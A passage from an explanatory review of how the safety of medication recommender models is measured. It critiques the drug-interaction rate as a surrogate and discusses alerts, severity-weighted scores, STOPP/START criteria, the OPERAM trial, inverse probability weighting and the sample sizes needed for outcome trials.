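Counting favourable studies is crude because it gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large trial. Most of the 69 studies also had weaknesses that could exaggerate the benefit. Only 13 were randomized, and two of those clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. Of the other 56, only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. Simple before-and-after comparisons can be very misleading, as the Australian control hospitals show.

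*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is also more positive than Holbrook and colleagues. It finds moderately strong evidence that medication alerts reduce errors but only weak evidence that they reduce injuries. The evidence that improved or better-targeted alerts reduce injuries is moderately strong. The review covers many kinds of alert, and it warns that the net benefit is hard to estimate because some studies measured the benefits and others measured the harms.

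The reviews are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Alerts can help patients, especially when they account for the individual patient, but warnings that two listed drugs appear together have not clearly reduced injuries. The interaction rate is similar to those warnings because it also ignores the patient's circumstances.

### From alerts to recommenders

Doctors usually override interaction alerts, which appear after they have chosen a drug. The disappointing results for alerts might therefore reflect how rarely doctors follow them, rather than how avoiding interacting pairs affects patients. A recommender could have more influence because it would propose a set of drugs before the doctor chooses.

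Suppose that avoiding every listed pair would prevent 30% of injuries from interactions, and that doctors follow one alert in five, at random. The alerts would then prevent 6% of the injuries, a benefit too small for the existing trials to detect. A recommender whose suggestions doctors always accepted would prevent the full 30%. Holbrook and colleagues' results can't rule out this larger benefit.

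But doctors don't choose at random which alerts to follow. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* says that doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts in intensive care, and that about 84% of these overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. For every 100 alerts, that gives roughly these numbers:

| What the doctor did | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the alert | 10 |
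| Overrode it appropriately | 76 |
| Overrode it inappropriately | 14 |

If a recommender prevented all 100 pairs and doctors accepted its suggestions, it would correct 14 poor decisions and reverse 76 reasonable ones. Many of the 76 changes might do little harm, since a substitute is often available. But a model like SafeDrug may not recommend one, so some patients would go without a drug. The 14 corrections would have to prevent enough harm to make up for that.

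The opioid analysis also gives a reason to doubt that a recommender would avoid the relevant interactions. Doctors who saw the alerts knew the patient's dose, kidney function and pain, yet the potential interactions they removed seem to have been mostly irrelevant. SafeDrug's penalty uses none of this information, so it is unlikely to be better at reducing the relevant ones than the doctors were, although the rest of the model does use the patient's diagnoses.

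A recommender could also cause delays like those in Philadelphia, and they might be harder to notice. The clinicians there knew that the software had blocked a drug. A doctor using a recommender sees the drugs it proposes, with no sign that a penalty during training made it less likely to propose another, so the doctor has to think of the missing drug unprompted. AHRQ lists overdependence among the unintended effects of alerts, and people could also depend too much on a recommender, assuming that a drug is unnecessary because the model didn't suggest it.

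Using drug classes would make the problem worse. Warfarin is in B01A and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is in J01E. If the interaction table marks those classes as interacting, the penalty discourages the antibiotic for patients on any drug in B01A, including heparin, which hospitals give to many patients to prevent clots. The researchers in Philadelphia blocked two specific drugs because of an interaction that works mainly by slowing the breakdown of warfarin. Heparin doesn't interact with the antibiotic in this way.

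A recommender could improve on alerts in some respects by suggesting a suitable alternative before the doctor has settled on a drug, without interrupting anyone. The hospital's software would still check the final order, so a set of drugs with fewer listed interactions would trigger fewer alerts, provided the recommender and the software used similar interaction tables. That would save time and might lead doctors to pay more attention to the remaining alerts, which could be a benefit even if the recommender itself prevented no injuries.

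All of these effects depend on how often doctors would accept a recommended set of drugs unchanged. If they routinely rewrote it, a lower interaction rate would make little difference to patients, for better or worse. Frequent rewriting seems likely with today's models, because their Jaccard scores of around 0.5 mean that their recommendations differ from doctors' prescriptions on many drugs. Doctors would probably trust more accurate models more, and would then be less likely to add back a drug that the penalty had removed.

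## Other safety measures and how to test them against patient outcomes

Alerts that use facts about the patient have a better record than alerts that only look up drug pairs, so a recommender's safety score might also be more useful if it included such facts. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the interaction rate that account for the strength of the evidence, the severity of the interaction, the patient's other conditions or the drugs that a model leaves out. These are all surrogate measures too, and nobody seems to have checked any of them against outcomes in patients who receive a model's recommendations.

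### Weighting pairs by confidence or severity

The ordinary interaction rate counts every flagged pair as 1. A weighted rate gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1:

weighted rate = Σ wᵢⱼ / number of recommended pairs

If a set has ten pairs and two are flagged, with weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the ordinary rate is 20% and the weighted rate is 11%.

The confidence weights that Chok and colleagues took from TWOSIDES hardly changed the ranking of their eleven models. On MIMIC-III, only GAMENet and an older model called RETAIN, which were adjacent in the ranking, swapped places. The ranking changed a little more on MIMIC-IV, where RETAIN, in tenth place, swapped with HiRef, in eighth. But these weights don't reflect how dangerous a drug pair is.

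Weighting interactions by severity addresses that problem. Jiang and colleagues do this in SEMPA, a recommender in which one language model proposes a prescription and another critiques it. They give a minor interaction a weight of 0.1, a moderate one 0.4 and a severe one 1. For a set of 20 drugs with 15 flagged pairs, the score is 0.008 if all 15 interactions are minor and 0.079 if all are severe.

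SEMPA is supposed to remove drugs until this score is at most 0.5. As published, that limit is far too loose to matter, because a set in which every pair had a moderate interaction would score 0.4 and pass. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the module that applies this limit and checks for contraindications, the ordinary interaction rate rose only from 0.0172 to 0.0181. The weights are also a matter of judgement. They treat ten minor interactions as equal to one severe one, and reference works often disagree about which interactions are severe.

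*MedConsultBench* counts only the drug pairs that its database labels as major or contraindicated, instead of weighting pairs by severity. Among 19 language models, the average share of such pairs ranged from 0.015 for GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting to 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The share was 0.0000 for the doctors in the real online consultations on which the test is based.

That perfect score may partly result from how the database was built. The database draws on drug labels, guidelines, and how often doctors prescribe the drugs together. If combinations get a lower severity grade because they are common, the measure favors common practice, much as the count of "adverse" pairs does.

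### Conflicts with the patient's condition

*MedConsultBench* separately reports a patient-conflict rate, the share of recommended drugs that are unsuitable for the particular patient. The rate was 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.04 for GPT-5.1 and 0.0002 for the doctors. The interaction rate misses this kind of error because a drug can be dangerous for a patient without interacting with another drug.

A third score is the share of plans that break no serious rule about contraindications, interactions or doses. The benchmark's developers tested it on 50 cases by comparing GPT-5.1 with three kinds of useless response.

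| Response | Share of plans with no serious violation |
|---|---|
| Refusing to give medical advice | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 |
| Fixed questions that ignore the patient | 0.88 |
| Random diagnosis and treatment | 0.72 |

A system that refuses to treat anyone therefore gets the best safety score. The benchmark also gives it zero for diagnosis, but a reader who saw only the safety score would pick the wrong system.

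The interaction rate has the same weakness. When Jiang and colleagues removed the language model that criticizes SEMPA's proposals, the interaction rate fell to zero and the Jaccard score fell from 0.31 to 0.19. They explain that the remaining model produced small, very cautious prescriptions that didn't cover the patients' diagnoses, which they call a harm of omission and not an improvement in safety.

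### Counting the drugs that are missing

Geriatricians have measures that count omitted drugs as well as inappropriate ones. The Beers Criteria, published by the American Geriatrics Society, list drugs that people aged 65 and over should usually avoid. STOPP is a similar European list, and its companion START lists drugs that older patients with certain conditions should be taking, such as an ACE inhibitor for some kinds of heart failure. A model can't improve its START score by recommending fewer drugs.

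Jiang and colleagues checked SEMPA's recommendations against all three lists. Compared with RETAIN, SEMPA had 61% fewer prescriptions flagged by Beers, triggered 58% fewer STOPP rules and covered 34% more of the drugs that START calls for.

This is a better kind of safety check than the interaction rate, but the results are hard to interpret. The paper gives no absolute counts, and its appendix repeats the three percentages without a breakdown by rule. A 61% reduction could mean a fall from 100 flagged prescriptions to 39 or from 18 to 7. RETAIN is also a weak baseline, since it dates from 2016 and has no interaction control. It recommends about 24 drugs per patient, while SEMPA recommends 19.5, so part of the fall in flagged drugs comes from recommending fewer drugs. The START result is the most persuasive of the three because recommending fewer drugs would not reduce omissions. A comparison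 with the doctors' own prescriptions would have been more useful.

The measures can conflict, as in the paper's case of a 71-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function. SEMPA's final list of nine drugs includes both lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, and spironolactone. Recommending them would improve the model's score on a count of needed drugs, but would worsen its interaction rate if the table lists the pair. Neither measure includes whether anyone plans to test the man's potassium, which probably matters more to his safety than either score.

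Lists written for older people in general also fit intensive care poorly. Jiang and colleagues examined the 23 encounters in which SEMPA's recommendations least matched the doctors' decisions. In six, the Beers Criteria conflicted with the usual intensive-care guidelines, for instance on sedatives for delirium, and the two language models' repeated exchanges did not resolve the conflict. In another eight, SEMPA dropped a whole class of drugs because of kidney or liver problems when a lower dose would have been enough.

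Jiang and colleagues also had two language models, GLM-5 and GPT-4o, rate each prescription for safety and other qualities, but such ratings can't replace a clinician's review. Both gave the best ratings to SEMPA, which runs on GLM-5. Jiang and colleagues write that the two language models ranked the methods identically on every quality, but in their table, GLM-5 ranked RETAIN second of the five methods for safety and GPT-4o ranked it last. Both also gave GAMENet the best or joint-best overall score among the four older models, although it recommended nearly the same 25 drugs to almost every patient.

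### Rules that use dose, route and laboratory results

An interaction rule can specify when a pair of drugs is dangerous. Malone's *Meaningful Drug Interaction Alerts* describes a project that wrote such rules for common interactions. The rules take into account the exact drug, its dose and route, and the patient's conditions and laboratory results. At one academic hospital, rules for eight interactions would have removed 1,584 alerts, 52.4% of those the team examined.

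Setting the limits is difficult. Malone notes that the evidence for most interactions comes from case reports and pharmacological theory, and that studies often don't report the dose or laboratory value at which a combination becomes risky. A rule that warns about spironolactone only above a certain potassium level may therefore rely on an expert's estimate of that level, even if the rule looks precise.

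In *When Context Matters for Credible Measurement of Drug-Drug Interactions*, Lelong, Dahamna and colleagues measured how much such details change the count. They used 916,584 daily prescriptions from Rouen University Hospital in 2017 and the 256 interactions that the French national list classes as contraindicated, then applied filters one after another.

| Filter, added to those above it | Daily prescriptions with an interaction |
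|---|---|
| None | 3.90% |
| Remove pairs in which a substance interacts with itself | 3.26% |
| Keep only the substances that the interaction concerns | 2.86% |
| Keep only the relevant forms, such as tablets | 2.67% |
| Keep only products with the relevant indication | 2.15% |
| Keep only products with a relevant strength | 2.10% |
| Assume that the patient lacks the required risk factors | 0.89% |

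A drug's form matters when checking for interactions. For example, the antibiotic fusidic acid can be dangerous with statins, but only four of the 20 fusidic acid products on the French market act throughout the body.

Some interactions matter only if the patient has a further risk factor, such as low potassium or a past stomach ulcer. Lelong and colleagues had no data on these factors, so they calculated the last figure in the table by assuming that no patient had any of them. The true frequency is therefore probably between 0.89% and 2.10%. They also didn't check whether the remaining interactions harmed anyone.

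Most recommenders output only drug classes, so there is no named drug, dose or route to check against rules like these. The patient's condition is easier to check because MIMIC includes laboratory results. Evaluators could already count how often a model recommends a potassium-raising drug pair for patients with high potassium, which would be more informative than counting the pair for all patients.

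Even a carefully chosen list can have gaps. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* applied an international consensus list to new admissions and found that it lacked three important combinations. One, opioids with gabapentin and related drugs, can slow breathing dangerously.

### OPERAM: better prescribing without clearly fewer admissions

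A measure can be more sensible than the interaction rate and still fail to predict patient outcomes. Researchers have based a large randomized trial on STOPP and START, but they used the criteria to guide doctors rather than to score models.

Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*, enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. The patients had at least three chronic conditions and took a median of nine drugs. The researchers randomly assigned hospital doctors, along with their patients, to usual care or a medication review. In the review, a doctor and a pharmacist used software that applies STOPP and START, checks for drug interactions, and checks whether doses are suitable for patients with poor kidney function. They then discussed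 the proposed changes with the patient and the treating doctor. The whole process took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

The review found inappropriate prescribing in 86% of the patients in that group. Two months later, 62% of those patients had at least one recommended change in place, usually a stopped drug. Over a year, however, 21.9% of the review group had a hospital admission caused by their drugs, compared with 22.4% of the usual-care group (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.17). Deaths (0.90, 0.71 to 1.13) and falls (0.96, 0.79 to 1.15) also showed no clear difference.

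In absolute terms, the interval for admissions runs from roughly 47 fewer to 33 more per 1,000 patients. A 30% reduction, which Blum and colleagues had planned the trial to detect, is therefore unlikely, but a smaller, worthwhile one is still possible. The review also had limited reach, because only 491 of the 963 patients in that group, about half, had a recommendation carried out.

The share of patients with an interaction barely changed. *Prevalence of drug-drug interactions in older people before and after hospital admission* (Zerah, Henrard and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,950 of the trial's patients. Of these, 54% had at least one potentially significant interaction on admission, 58% at discharge and 57% a year later. The rise during the hospital stay was statistically significant only under usual care, so the review may have prevented some new interactions. But OPERAM didn't reduce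 interactions enough to test whether reducing them helps patients, so it is mainly evidence about STOPP and START.

Other research has also found effects on prescribing more often than on patient outcomes. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* (Lampe, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of prescribing software outside hospitals. Nine of the 15 studies whose main outcome was about prescribing, such as the number of errors, found a significant effect, compared with only one of the five whose main outcome was harm to patients. The NHS's *Medication review versus usual care to improve drug therapies* summarizes a study of 200 hospital patients in which inappropriate prescriptions fell by 38% but patients didn't go home any sooner.

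This pattern probably has two partial explanations. Many prescribing errors do no harm, so correcting them can't help patients much. Harm is also much rarer than error, so a study large enough to detect a drop in errors is often too small to detect a drop in injuries.

### What a valid surrogate requires

A safety measure is a valid surrogate for patient outcomes only if changing the measure changes the outcomes. Showing that patients with worse scores do worse isn't enough, because people on many interacting drugs are usually sicker and would have more injuries and deaths even if the interactions were harmless.

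The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in 1989. Let Z be the treatment (here, which recommender the doctor uses), S the surrogate and T the outcome for the patient. Besides being linked to the outcome, the surrogate must satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once the surrogate's value is known, the patient's chances of each outcome do not depend on which treatment produced that value. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate.

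The interaction rate can't pass a test against patient outcomes, because two models could have the same rate even though their patients would fare differently. One model might avoid combinations that cause bleeding, while the other adds unnecessary drugs that rarely interact.

Few surrogates in medicine pass such a strict test, and researchers often settle for a weaker one. They collect many trials and compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients. If the treatments that lower the surrogate most also prevent the most harm, the surrogate can help predict the result of the next trial of a similar treatment. Blood pressure does well on this test for many drugs that lower it.

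Testing whether larger reductions in the interaction rate lead to fewer injuries would require several trials in which recommenders or alerts lowered the rate by different amounts and researchers also counted injuries. The existing alert trials are too few, and recorded too few injuries, to show such a relationship. As a cheaper first check, a hospital could have clinicians review a few hundred recommendations from models with different rates. If the models with lower rates didn't produce fewer clinically relevant interactions, there would be little reason to expect fewer injuries.

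### Estimating outcomes from old records

Comparing patients in hospital records who received a drug with those who didn't can mislead in the same way as the side-effect reports behind TWOSIDES. The reason a drug was prescribed may also affect the outcome, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with heart failure, all taking an ACE inhibitor, doctors added spironolactone for most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

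| Heart failure | Spironolactone | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | yes | 320 | 96 | 30% |
| Severe | no | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Mild | yes | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Mild | no | 480 | 48 | 10% |

Among both severe and mild cases, patients who took spironolactone had a lower death rate than those who didn't. Overall, though, 102 of the 440 patients who took it died (23.2%), compared with 80 of the 560 who didn't (14.3%). Anyone who ignored severity would wrongly conclude that the combination increases the risk of death.

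Now suppose that a recommender has learned to avoid the pair and never suggests spironolactone. To estimate the death rate if doctors followed it, researchers can keep only the patients whose treatment matches its advice and give each one a weight:

weight = 1 / probability that doctors made the recommended choice for a patient like this

Doctors left out spironolactone for 80 of the 400 severe cases, a probability of 0.2, so each of those 80 patients gets a weight of 5 and together they stand for all 400. The mild cases without it get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The estimated number of deaths is

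32 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 220

out of 1,000 patients, or 22.0%. The actual death rate was 18.2%, so following the recommender would cause about 38 more deaths per 1,000 patients. This method is known as importance sampling or inverse probability weighting.

Like the matching of side-effect reports, it can correct only for what the records contain. MIMIC has many measurements, but it can't include everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

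The method also becomes unreliable when few patients match the recommendation. Suppose doctors had given spironolactone to all but four of the 400 severe cases. Each of those four would have a weight of 100. With the mild cases as before, the estimated death rate would be 6% if none of the four died, 16% if one did and 26% if two did, so one patient's outcome could determine whether the recommender looked excellent or dangerous.

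Researchers can detect this problem by calculating the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

This is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. It is 364 in the original example, where 560 patients match, but only 25 in the second, where 484 match. If doctors had given spironolactone to every severe case, the records would contain no information about how such patients do without it, and weighting could not supply that information.

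It is far harder to find patients whose whole prescription matches the model's recommendation. If doctors ordered each of 20 recommended classes with an independent probability of 0.7, they would order all 20 for about one patient in 1,250, and most of those patients would also have been given something the model didn't recommend. Testing one change at a time is more practical. Among patients taking a flagged pair from which the model would drop a particular drug, researchers could compare those whose doctors stopped that drug with similar patients whose doctors continued it. This wouldn't evaluate the whole prescription, but it would test the kind of change that the interaction penalty is meant to produce.

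### Recommenders scored on outcomes

Some recent papers judge treatment models by estimated patient outcomes. Many of these models use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a series of choices that lead to a good result. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of the field, says that testing such models on patients in real time is rarely feasible because of the risk. Researchers therefore estimate the results from historical records, and the review finds that the methods they use are largely inconsistent across studies.

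*medDreamer* (2025) uses several versions of the weighting method and lists the effective sample size among its measures. It also plots patients' death rate against the difference between the model's dose and the doctor's. According to the paper, a good model should produce a V shape, with the lowest death rate where the two doses match. But doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are unusually sick, which could produce a V even if the model's advice were no better than theirs.

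*SAFER* (2025) instead trains a neural network to predict death from a patient's features and treatment, then replaces the actual treatment with the recommended one and calculates how much the predicted death rate falls. This gives an estimate for every patient, including those whose treatment differed from the recommendation, but confounding can bias the estimate just as easily. In the heart-failure example, a network trained without data on severity would predict a death rate of 14.3% without spironolactone. A recommender that never suggested the drug would therefore seem to cut the death rate from 18.2% to 14.3%, when following it would raise the rate to 22.0%. The paper states that the method assumes the records contain all the confounding factors.

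*EHR-MPC* (2026) uses weighting and a simulator trained on hospital records to test models that choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator starts from a patient's first day in intensive care and generates the following days as the model picks each day's treatment. It does not need matching patients, but the results depend on how accurate its predictions are. The paper's own system also plans treatments using a simulated patient, which could give it an unfair advantage when a simulator is used to evaluate it. *EHR-MPC* partly addresses this by testing the system when it plans with a less accurate simulation.

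Results like these should be compared with those of a simple rule. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) evaluates a model that recommends whether to change a drug's dose. On the paper's main measure of recovery, the estimated success rate rose from 22.1% under the doctors' treatment to between 40.9% and 45.8% under the model's. But lowering the dose for everyone did about as well, so there was little sign that personalizing the recommendations helped. The study also measured readmissions for heart failure within 30 days, which is sensible because a change that helps one organ can harm another.

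These models are designed to improve patient outcomes directly, but none of the comparisons tests whether a lower interaction rate leads to better outcomes. Methods for testing this exist, at least for single changes to a prescription.

Such a study could use a check for bias from OPERAM. Blum and colleagues tracked deaths from cancer, which a medication review shouldn't affect within a year, so a difference between the groups would have pointed to bias. If avoiding flagged pairs appeared to reduce cancer deaths in an analysis of old records, the analysis's other results would be suspect too.

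Data from a randomized trial are better than ordinary records because chance, not the doctor's judgement, determined the treatment. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* uses data from the OPERAM trial, with death as the outcome, to assess models that choose who should get a medication review. Researchers can test a recommender this way only if a trial randomized the choice that the recommender makes.

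### How large a trial would have to be

The most direct test would give two groups of doctors recommenders that differ only in whether they were trained with the interaction penalty. Comparing a recommender with usual care would mix the effect of fewer flagged drug pairs with every other effect of using the software.

Such a trial would have to be very large because interactions seldom cause recognized harm. In the Australian chart review, they harmed 11 of 1,170 patients, or 0.94%. Suppose that the penalty prevented a fifth of this harm, which would bring it down to 0.75%. For a comparison of two proportions, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

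n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.0094 and p₂ = 0.00752, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.00931 + 0.00746) / 0.00188² ≈ 37,000

or about 74,000 patients in total. The same formula gives the power of smaller trials.

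| Patients per group | Chance of detecting a fall from 0.94% to 0.75% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 31% |
| 20,000 | 54% |
| 37,000 | 80% |

In a trial with 1,000 patients per group, we would expect nine or ten injured patients in one group and seven or eight in the other. A trial of that size would fail to detect the benefit 93% of the time, so a null result would be very weak evidence that avoiding interactions doesn't help. The same is true of null results from most of the alert trials that counted injuries.

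The true requirement would be larger still. Doctors who saw one version of the recommender might carry its habits over to other patients, so researchers would have to randomize doctors or wards, as in OPERAM. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less information. OPERAM's planners assumed 25 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between them. Those figures multiply the sample size by

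1 + (25 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.48

and raise the requirement to about 55,000 patients per group.

A trial could be smaller if it enrolled patients at higher risk. In the study of older people that found gaps in the consensus list, 4% had visible effects of an interaction when they arrived at the hospital. If interactions harmed 4% of a trial's patients and the penalty again prevented a fifth of that harm, the trial would need 8,500 patients per group, or about 12,600 if it randomized doctors instead of patients. That is still several times the size of OPERAM, but a large hospital network could run such a trial if its electronic records identified most of the injuries. Pharmacists would have to review a sample of charts in both groups, because computer searches miss some injuries.
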